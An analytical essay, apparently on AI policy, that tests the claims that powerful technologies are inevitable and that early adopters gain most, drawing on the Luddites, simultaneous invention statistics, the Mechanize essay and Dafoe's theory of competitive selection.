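# Are powerful technologies unstoppable, and do early adopters gain the most? The historical claims and their bearing on AI

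## What the two claims say and where they came from

Two claims recur in public argument about new technology. The inevitability claim is that someone will develop a powerful and useful technology, and people will use it, whatever anyone decides. The early-adopter claim is that the people, firms or states that take up a technology first gain the most from it. The inevitability claim belongs to technological determinism, a family of views holding that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Both claims are older than computers. They are now influential in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone who accepts both has little reason to consider restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology despite having reason to want it.

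Each claim has a weak form that is fairly easy to defend and a strong form that is much harder to defend. People often argue for the weak form and then act on the strong one.

### The inevitability claim

Whether a technology is ever invented, when it is invented and how widely people then use it are separate questions. Wide use can come long after invention. Hero of Alexandria described a working steam device, the aeolipile, in the first century AD, but steam did not drive mills until the eighteenth century. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) used this case to distinguish the discovery of a machine from its application. Another of his examples was the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not take hold in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded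 in America, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder it.

The weak form of the inevitability claim is that if research continues, someone will eventually invent the technology. The strong form adds that the technology will arrive soon and spread widely, and that governments, firms and the public can change only who has it first. A fifty-year halt would refute the strong form for most practical purposes but would still be consistent with the weak form.

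Borretti (2026) stresses this gap in *On Inevitability*, where he criticizes the belief that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is bound to come. He points out that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that much time. A speaker can therefore argue from what is likely a million years from now to what we should build today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since he will die someday, he may as well die now. He suggests attaching a number of years, so that "10-inevitable" would mean certain to happen within ten years. This seems useful because once someone names ten years, others can ask what the technology needs, who could build it in that time and who could prevent them.

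### The early-adopter claim

"Gain" has two meanings here. A relative gain puts the adopter ahead of its rivals, while an absolute gain leaves it better off than before. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year. If only one buys a new machine, it earns 14 and the other earns 6. If both buy the machine, competition lowers prices, both have to pay for the machine, and each earns 9. Each firm does better by buying whatever the other does, since 14 is more than 10 and 9 is more than 6, yet both end up poorer than they began. Their customers may benefit from the lower prices. So a finding that adopters do better than non-adopters does not show whether adoption made the adopters richer, let alone everyone else.

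The benefits of adopting early also depend on who the adopter is. A firm that moves early can cut its costs before its competitors do, but it can also pay a high price for an immature product that they later buy for much less. A worker who learns a new tool early may earn more for a time, but that premium tends to shrink as colleagues learn the same tool, and the employer may keep most of the extra output. States often care about their power relative to other states, so one side's gain is nearly the other's loss. This is probably why the early-adopter claim sounds most convincing in defence.

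The weak form of the claim is that early adopters do somewhat better than late ones on average. The strong form is that the first to adopt get a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that comes from being first rather than from skill or resources, and that those who wait never catch up. Evidence for the strong form is hard to collect because early adopters are often firms and countries that were already large, rich and well run.

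### How the claims support each other

The two claims support each other. If a technology is coming anyway, the only choice is whether to adopt it early or late, and that choice is easy if early adopters gain the most. If early adopters gain the most, every firm and state also has a motive to adopt, which makes the technology hard to stop. A person who starts with either claim can therefore come to believe both without having shown either separately.

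The loop depends on the strong forms of the claims. Nobody has a reason to hurry just because somebody will build a technology eventually. There has to be a rival who will build it soon, and what a rival does depends partly on what it thinks everyone else is doing. Belief in the claims can therefore help make them come true. The historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses this problem in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). His main example is the letter that the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote and Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. It alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a uranium bomb and to signs of German interest, and it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to build the weapon before Germany could. As Zachary notes, Germany never mounted a sustained effort, so the race was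 mostly one-sided, though the American fear of coming second was real.

### From Butler to Bostrom

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate on determinism to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Marx's remark is about how machines affect a society that has them. A letter to a New Zealand newspaper is an early text on the separate question of whether anyone could refuse the machines.

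Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep near Christchurch, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life in which humans do the selecting. Out of self-interest, they keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines keep getting better. Butler thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the earth, though he expected this only "in the course of ages". He then proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved "the mischief is already done".

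Butler's letter is at least half a joke, but people have repeated its last step in earnest ever since. He took the difficulty of imagining a halt as proof that no halt could happen, and he did not mention anyone who had tried.

The phrase "steam-engine time" comes from Charles Fort, an American collector of reports of strange events. He thought a society can't discover the use of steam engines before steam-engine time, just as a tree can't blossom before spring. Later writers have used the phrase for simultaneous invention, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. But in *Lo!*, Fort (1931) made the odder claim that human society is part of a single organism with its own growth plan. He suggested that gold was strewn in California to prepare for the settlement of the American West, and he compared the railways that replaced wagon trails to the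 bone that replaces cartilage in an embryo. These ideas are not evidence about invention. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had by then collected real cases of simultaneous invention, which make a far better argument.

The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the idea a darker form in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954. He wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods people find by looking for the most efficient way to do something, whether in offices, armies or factories. Ellul thought that once a civilisation accepts efficiency as its standard, nobody really chooses between methods any more, because the most efficient one is adopted automatically. His argument is difficult to test against what happened to any single invention because it is about a whole civilisation.

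Heilbroner was more careful, and his essay is still a good short statement of what a determinist can reasonably defend. He believed that productive technology develops in a fixed order, so a society cannot reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Technology seems to advance in small steps, so we find no experiments with electricity in 1500. And informed people can predict technology's general direction some decades ahead.

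He saw two deeper constraints behind these, the stock of knowledge at a given time and the practical skill of an age's industries. A useful steam engine, for example, needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting piston to cylinder. Other trades must also be able to change along with the new machine, which takes specialised labour and a good deal of accumulated capital.

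Heilbroner did not think that any of this amounted to proof, and he hedged it heavily. His sequence applies only to societies that are interested in developing such technology in the first place. Rewards and government policy affect which fields advance. Cheap labour, and slavery above all, tends to discourage machinery. He borrowed the term "soft determinism" for what was left. He also gave determinism a date. In market societies since about 1700, technical change has come at people as an impersonal force, because markets drove it and governments had only rudimentary means of controlling it. The problem would remain, he wrote, until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this account the apparent momentum of technology is partly a fact about weak institutions, and institutions can change. (Heilbroner later wrote more about how market pressure works.)

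A decade later the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, suggested a simpler reason why technical change looks inevitable, which is that "no one bothered to ask" whether there were other possibilities. He also noted that the meaning of "technology" had broadened. Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, especially of the more important manufactures. By 1961 the definition covered all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, and everyday use was broader still. Nobody can stop "technology" in the 1961 sense, since that would mean stopping most of economic life, but this does not show that any particular machine is unstoppable.

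The version that has most influenced thinking about AI comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who spoke at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own, after which they could no longer predict events. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought no one could prevent it, and that the work would go on even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

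This argument joins the two claims in a single sentence. It holds only if the advantage is large, some capable party stays outside the ban, and that party can do the work without anyone stopping it. Vinge argued only for the first of these conditions. His own example weakens the second, because if every government is in deadly fear of the technology, "someone else" has to be a private group working in secret or a government that cheats. Whether either could succeed depends on how much equipment the work requires and how easily others can detect it, and Vinge discussed neither. He was less fatalistic than people who quote him tend to be. He allowed that machine intelligence might prove impossible, and he insisted that "we are the initiators", free to set the conditions from which the process starts.

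The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the weak form with the most care, as the "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The reasoning is that leaving a line of research unfunded only delays the capability, because general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds, or people will reach the same capability by another route.

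Bostrom noted that the conjecture could be false if some physically possible capability is too difficult ever to reach, or if people simply never develop a technology that they could have developed. The conjecture could also be true but its condition might not be met, because research effectively stops. He added that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all, and that what happens may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. He allowed that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or not at all.

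The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* keeps Bostrom's condition but extends the conjecture to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, whereas Bostrom wrote only of important basic ones. A larger limitation is that the conjecture has no deadline. A century-long halt to one technology would be consistent with it, so it gives almost no guidance to a government deciding what to permit in the next ten years.

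### The Luddites

People who make the inevitability claim usually cite a historical example. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) describes the standard comparison, in which anyone who resists AI is as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. The comparison is partly wrong about these weavers, the Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd.

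The movement began in 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on a machine that was already more than two hundred years old. They accepted the stocking frame itself but objected to employers who cut wages, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that were cut from a sheet of cloth and sewn up. The knitters mostly broke those employers' frames and left others alone.

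The legend is closer to the truth in Yorkshire. Croppers there, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, opposed the gig mill and the shearing frame, machines that would replace them. But the law had been on their side until 1809, when Parliament repealed a Tudor statute restricting gig mills, along with other old regulations of the woollen trade. In Lancashire, where food was expensive and wages were low, crowds attacked factories that used power looms in the spring of 1812.

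State force, rather than better machines, defeated the Luddites. The government sent about 12,000 troops into the disturbed districts. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. Workers also had few peaceful options. The Combination Acts banned trade unions, and when the knitters drafted a bill to regulate their trade, the House of Commons passed it but the House of Lords rejected it.

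The episode is a poor example of a technology winning whatever anyone decides, because it plainly involved a series of decisions about whose property to protect and which laws to keep, made by people with the power to decide differently. A determinist might reply that perhaps competition with other countries forced Parliament to side with the mill owners, and the soldiers only enforced what that competition had made unavoidable. That may be so, but the determinist would have to show it.

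### The claims about AI

Eisikovits found the same pattern of argument in several fields. In business, advocates of AI tell companies and workers that they will fall behind unless they use it in their work. In education, they warn teachers that students who never learn to use it will be uncompetitive in the job market. In defence, they say that a country must invest heavily in AI weapons or be at a disadvantage to China and Russia. Each argument combines the claim that AI will shape the future whether people like it or not with the claim that those who don't learn to use it will be left out. Eisikovits thinks the defence version has real force because the stakes are high and the rivals are real, but he worries that it leads people to overlook the chance of agreeing limits with those rivals.

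Since then, people who agree on little else have come to share the inevitability claim. The start-up Mechanize devoted an essay to it in 2025. In a video lecture on AI and jobs that October, the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders said that hardly anyone disputes the "transformative impact" that AI and robots will have, and that the real disagreement is over who gains and who loses, a passage Zachary quotes. President Joe Biden, in his farewell address of January 2025, called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time" and asked for safeguards.

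Zachary reads both men as determinists, who treat AI as an outside force that people can at best limit with guardrails. This seems a little harsh, since Biden also said that "the people must govern", and Sanders wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for all. But Sanders's proposals do concern how to share out the effects of AI, and he takes its arrival as given. Winner had described the same attitude some twenty-five years before, in one of his later essays, which Zachary quotes. Winner wrote that scholars had largely given up determinism, while almost everyone else still believed that people "must scramble to catch up".

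Borretti, writing in August 2026, describes how the belief affects the people closest to the technology. He paraphrases the AI executive as thinking "it's inevitable, and it's coming soon, so we need to build it first", and says the national-security official sees a race against China that America has to win. He argues that many people who work on AI safety reason from the same premise, so they look for ways to make superintelligence go well and do not consider trying to prevent it. These are a critic's descriptions, and he quotes no executive or official, but they show how the premise can lead people with quite different aims to the same practical conclusion.

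Eisikovits adds that AI companies make money from adoption, so they have an interest in the public seeing it as inevitable. That interest is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. His counterexample is the smartphone, which came to seem permanent over fifteen years. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health emerged, and school districts across the United States started to ban phones. The bans changed how widely children use phones during the school day, even though the technology remained available.

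## The view that inventions arrive once the conditions are ripe

The best evidence for the inevitability claim is how common simultaneous invention is. In 1922 Ogburn and Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases, according to the economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton also observed that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered independently and repeatedly since the early nineteenth century.

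### Simultaneous invention

The fullest popular version of the argument comes from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. In the chapter *Convergence* of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) discusses the electric railroad, which had at least six rival claimants. He quotes Ogburn and Thomas, who ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Kelly answers yes, arguing that once the supporting technologies exist, the next step occurs to many people at once, and if one of them doesn't take it, another will. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876, and several other people had built working models years earlier.

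Kelly argues that most duplicate inventions go unrecorded, because scientists drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, and many others work in secret or never publish. This is his reply to the objection that a few hundred coincidences prove little when there are millions of inventions. Merton went as far as to say that "all singleton discoveries are imminent multiples".

Kelly says that only the general form of an invention is inevitable. Historians have listed 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament, wiring and base. Wartime secrecy makes the four-factor formula, which helps to determine whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, an unusually clean test. Six teams of physicists derived it independently, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Only two of the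 teams used the formula in their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory.

Similarly, two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor about two months after Bell Labs did. In an earlier version of the chapter, *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly adds that Westinghouse saw no home market for transistors and closed the laboratory, while the United States invested heavily in semiconductors. He also admits that the particulars are "often more important to us than the inexorable". This is a large concession, since governments and firms mostly make decisions about particulars.

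### Inventions on separate continents

Oceans kept some peoples apart for thousands of years, so comparing their histories is the closest we can come to running history twice. Hunters in the Americas and in Southeast Asia both invented the blowgun, and both used similar padded darts and poisons. They also held the blowgun in the same odd way, with both hands near the mouth and the far end moving in small circles.

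Kelly looked for the same pattern in a list by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations. Each arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia or Australia, and 22 of them also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

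These figures are less impressive than they look. Some of the order is unavoidable, because nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. Kelly acknowledges this, though he points out that pottery came before metalworking everywhere, even though it didn't obviously have to. The bigger problem is that Troeng's list contains only innovations that arose in at least three regions. The correlation can show that these shared inventions came in a similar order, but to judge how different a rerun of history would be, we would also need to know how many inventions arose in only one region.

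### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, draw the boldest conclusion from this kind of evidence. *The future of AI is already written* argues that people will end up with much the same technologies whatever they choose, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". It compares civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

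Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues start from the premise that each technology depends on earlier ones, and they add that people discover this order and cannot redesign it. As evidence, they cite inventions that different people made independently, such as the aluminium smelting process that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered in 1886. They also note that when the Spanish met the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both peoples had irrigated farmland, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a standing army. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

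Barnett and colleagues' modern example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It needed a great deal of compute, meaning the calculation used to train or run an AI system and the chips that perform it. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough compute first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after their estimate of when it became possible.

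Two years is quick, but this is a single case, and we know about it because it succeeded. To find out whether inventions usually follow soon after they become possible, we would also need to count the possible ones that nobody made. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, adds that choices helped to create the conditions for GPT-4. He notes that Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although this wasn't the most profitable thing to do. OpenAI started as a nonprofit that relied on donors. A determinist can reply that some other company would have found the same design before long. That may be true, but the determinist is then assuming that inventions come soon after they become possible, which the two-year gap was supposed to show.

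People have held back some technologies, and Barnett and colleagues explain this by whether a substitute exists, meaning another technology that does nearly the same job at a similar cost. They argue that restraint is easy and proves little when there is a substitute. Countries can restrict nuclear power, for instance, because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail when there is no substitute, and their main example is nuclear weapons. They also mention Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated by taking the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its attempts at control collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

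Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparently genuine counterexample. But they argue that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so we can learn little from a single generation without it. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

They think AI meets this condition because machines could in principle do any task. They don't think AI tools that assist workers can substitute for AI agents that replace them. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. So they expect agents to outcompete tools in the long run. Since they also expect full automation to bring great wealth and medical cures, they say we should speed it up. They end the essay by inviting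 software engineers to apply for jobs.

### What duplicates imply about missed discoveries

All these arguments rest on the inference that if several people made a discovery, somebody was bound to make it. The psychologist Dean Simonton examined this inference statistically by combining lists of multiple discoveries and counting how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. Kelly gives the total as 1,546 cases. Simonton's summaries of his own papers, *Abstracts 1-199*, give 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors for his 1979 study, so Kelly's larger number may come from other work or a different way of counting.

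The counts closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which arises when an event has many independent chances of happening, each of them small. If a possible discovery attracts *m* successful attempts on average in some period, the probability of exactly *k* successes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. If *m* is 1, the probability that nobody succeeds is e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability of exactly one success is also about 37%, which leaves about 26% for two or more.

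So out of 1,000 possible discoveries, people would miss 368, make 368 once and make 264 more than once. A historian could see only the 632 that someone made, and about 42% of those would have been made more than once. That share would look like strong evidence for inevitability, even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries. The table gives the results for other averages.

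| Average successful attempts | Nobody succeeds | One success | Two or more | Duplicates as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Simonton concluded that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", and that scientific and technical progress is therefore largely indeterminate. He thought the theory of the lone genius did no better, because luck mattered so much. Kelly uses the same curve to support inevitability. He takes it to mean that who finds what is close to random, so inventors are interchangeable. But inventors could be interchangeable and still all fail to make a particular discovery.

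Determinists can reasonably reply that a missed discovery can still be made later. If *m* stays at 1 per decade, people will still have missed 14% of possible discoveries after two decades, 5% after three and less than 1% after five. The model therefore fits the weak form of the inevitability claim quite well, provided people keep trying, but it gives much less support to the idea that inventions arrive on schedule.

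Both sides should also worry that the model estimates the number of discoveries nobody made by extending a curve beyond the data, since no list can include them. The calculation above also gives every discovery the same odds, which is surely wrong.

### How often duplication happens

Clancy points out that we can't estimate the rate of duplication from lists of famous duplicates, because the lists don't come from a survey of all ideas. He reviews several studies that come closer to a proper count.

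In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians. In Clancy's account, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Kelly uses the same survey as evidence that being beaten is normal. That is consistent with a low risk per project, since a scientist who does forty projects with a 2.5% risk each has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

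Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has better records. Researchers normally submit each finished structure to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. This allowed Hill and Stein to see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins without knowing it. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Painter and colleagues instead looked for new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 new words that authors used again in later years, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, because the same author may have written both papers, and he considers 2–3% plausible.

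The rate of simultaneous invention is much lower among patents. The United States used to award a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, and the patent office held formal proceedings to settle rival claims. Kelly cites a study that found that in 45% of these disputes, both parties could prove they had working models within six months of each other. But few patents were disputed in this way. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. Clancy calculates that even if every dispute was a true case of simultaneous invention, the rate was only about 0.02%.

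Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an idea if its discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it in any year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. He presents this as a rough estimate, and it assumes that the yearly chance stays constant.

Wars provide evidence on the same question because they cut scientists off from each other. After the First World War began, researchers' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers and found that the topics on the two sides grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and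 learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

However, these averages include many minor papers and patents. Hill and Stein estimated in advance how many citations each protein structure would attract, and found that the promising ones drew far more competitors. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that the world goes without it for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that someone is fairly sure to find the central ideas, but not the minor ones that branch off from them. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, since few people are looking for them.

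This partly supports Mechanize's argument. Few goals have looked more valuable in advance than highly capable AI, so if one group gave up, others would probably continue. The evidence gives much less support to the essay's further claim that the technology will come in roughly the same order and the same way. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, expects major technological paradigms to appear eventually but thinks people can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details.

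### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. They didn't have the potter's wheel either. They did have roads, including a raised limestone causeway at the Maya site of Coba that runs almost straight for over sixty miles.

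Some historians explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago isn't convinced, because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The llama example is weak evidence, since llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the wheeled toys. The wheelbarrow is a stronger objection. A determinist could reply that porters did better on rough ground, but then the efficient solution depends on the local terrain, animals and labour, so the same problem can have different efficient solutions in different places.

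The determinist would do better to say that the Mesoamericans did invent the wheel, as convergence predicts, but had little use for it. This defends the claim about invention but not the claim about use, and use is usually what a government wants to influence.

### Which societies count as evidence

People often dismiss such cases because the societies seem too remote or too simple to teach us about modern technology. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks dismissing them biases the conclusion. In *No True Scotland*, he considers five criteria for what counts as a real technological civilisation, and rejects them all as grounds for excluding societies that don't meet them.

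One way to decide which societies count as civilisations is to look for familiar features such as monuments, roads and a standing army. But if a society must have certain technologies to count, the finding that all civilisations had them is circular. The Mechanize list of what the Aztecs and Spaniards had in common comes close to this circularity. Judging societies by their surviving art favours those that built in stone. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall, but lightning eventually burned them down. Maas also rejects judging societies by their people's welfare, because many inventive states were oppressive, and by how long they lasted, because peoples with simpler technology sometimes defeated complex states.

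He takes the remaining criterion, closeness to the industrial revolution, most seriously. But historians disagree about whether that revolution depended mainly on coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement, so it's hard to say which earlier technologies mattered.

Maas quotes a later essay by Heilbroner that gives determinists their best answer. Heilbroner thought technical change before capitalism looked more contingent because there was no "economic force field" to guide it. If he was right, we can learn little about a world of competing firms from Mesoamerica's lack of carts. But determinists who accept this answer lose a good deal of their own evidence, because premodern societies would also be too different from ours to show that technology converges. They would have to give up Kelly's comparison of continents and the example of the Aztecs and the Spanish. Maas would rather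 count all these societies as evidence and weigh each case on its own terms, whether or not it supports determinism.

### Whether anything could refute the claim

Drago also argues that nothing could prove the Mechanize position wrong. He notes that the claim narrows partway through the essay, from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. After that, if someone points to a technology that people do without, Mechanize can reply that it wasn't decisive or that it may still come.

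This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle cloning, where they allow themselves decades or centuries. It seems less fair to the substitutes rule, which people could test if they wrote down beforehand how large an advantage a technology offers, how soon it offers it and what the nearest substitute costs. The rule would fail if capable countries then went without a technology that offered a large, quick advantage and had no substitute. Barnett and colleagues don't put numbers on "quick" or "nearly as cheap", so for now readers can decide what counts after seeing the result. Borretti's proposal to attach a number of years to "inevitable" would partly fix this.

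Drago has another objection to the rule, which I think is the stronger one—

governments can create substitutes. Solar and wind power once cost far more than fossil fuels, and subsidies kept them going until they could compete. Whether a technology has a substitute is therefore partly a matter of policy. He hopes that AI which assists people can become a similar alternative to AI which replaces them. His own company is working on this, so he has a stake in the answer, as the founders of Mechanize do.

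A determinist could say that renewable energy confirms the rule, since coal lost ground only when something else did its job as cheaply. That seems right, but it means that people who want restraint can work on a good enough alternative, so the rule no longer shows that restraint is hopeless.

### Accepting determinism without speeding up

Someone can accept most of the determinist's premises and still reject the conclusion that we should hurry. If technology largely shapes how societies live, full automation could be a reason for alarm. States that rely on oil revenue often treat their citizens worse than states that depend on their citizens' work, and a government that got its wealth from machines might need its people even less.

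How an outcome comes about can also matter, even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was never likely to keep its empire forever, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, a society that expects full automation may care a great deal about who will control the machines and how long it has to prepare. Delay also has a downside, because people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. So even if full automation is inevitable, the case for speed depends on how the harms of delay compare with the risks of being unprepared.

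Barnett and colleagues cover the benefits of automation only briefly, at the end of their essay. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, Barnett estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize expects redistribution to spread the new wealth widely enough for most people to live well without relying on wages. Drago doubts that governments would keep sharing that wealth with people whose work they no longer needed.

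## The view that rivalry forces adoption and rewards those who move first

Barnett and colleagues have a second argument, which would work even if inventions came in no particular order. They write that any nation that decides against AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world", and that companies that fail to see full automation coming will struggle or have to adapt. This argument doesn't require anyone to want the technology, since a government that wished no country had it might still adopt it because it expects a rival to do so.

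### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe turned this idea into a theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He had begun his doctorate at Cornell among social constructivists, who explain technology through the decisions, ideas and interests of the people involved. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, recalled that they had called determinism a straw man, a position that nobody serious held.

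Dafoe thinks the label "technological determinism" covers several claims that people should judge separately. One, which he calls technological politics, is that people build their aims into physical things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is technological momentum. Once Americans had spread their cities out for cars, it was hard to go back to dense, walkable centres. Winner emphasised unintended consequences, and pictured society adrift on a sea of them. A person could accept all of these claims and still think that people can stop any particular technology. The inevitability claim also needs an explanation of why some long-run trends continue even though many people resist them.

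Scholars who study a single invention tend to find choices and accidents, while those who compare centuries tend to find trends. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares the second group to someone who notices that, all over the world, the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. People who study how wind makes ripples would be wrong to dismiss this, even if nobody yet knew how the moon could move water. But the historical trends still need a mechanism to explain them, and Dafoe proposes one he calls military–economic adaptationism.

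Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. The others then have to copy that group or gradually lose trade, land and people to it. As this repeats, most surviving societies end up with the technology, whatever they would have preferred. This process is called competitive selection. Historians of technology have an old saying that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

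Dafoe describes several layers of selection. A few people can make whatever they like on a small scale, but to spread it they need resources, which exposes them to economic competition. Above that is military competition, which was rarely absent for long in most of history. Dafoe puts the environment at the top, because a society can outcompete its neighbours and still ruin the land it depends on.

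Competitive selection favours whatever makes a group more powerful, even if it leaves people worse off. Dafoe's example is the move from foraging to farming, after which the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell for thousands of years. Farming spread anyway, presumably because farmers could feed many more people on the same land and so outnumber their neighbours.

Defeats are rare, so much of the pressure comes from anticipating them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers can test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane and waiting for each to crash. In the same way, a government can imagine losing a war and reform before anyone attacks. But it may exaggerate the threat, as the Americans did with the German atomic bomb. Dafoe admits that a critic could attribute such behaviour to an ideology of military greatness rather than to real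 competitive pressure.

### Japan and the British electricity grid

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had turned away from what military and economic competition required. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who for more than two centuries ran a feudal society with samurai at the top, brought gun-making under central control and wanted little contact with foreigners. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships to open the country to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan did choose its own path, but could keep to it only as long as the Western powers left the country alone.

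Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that Japan could fall so far behind only because the sea protected it. A country on the steppes of Asia would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner.

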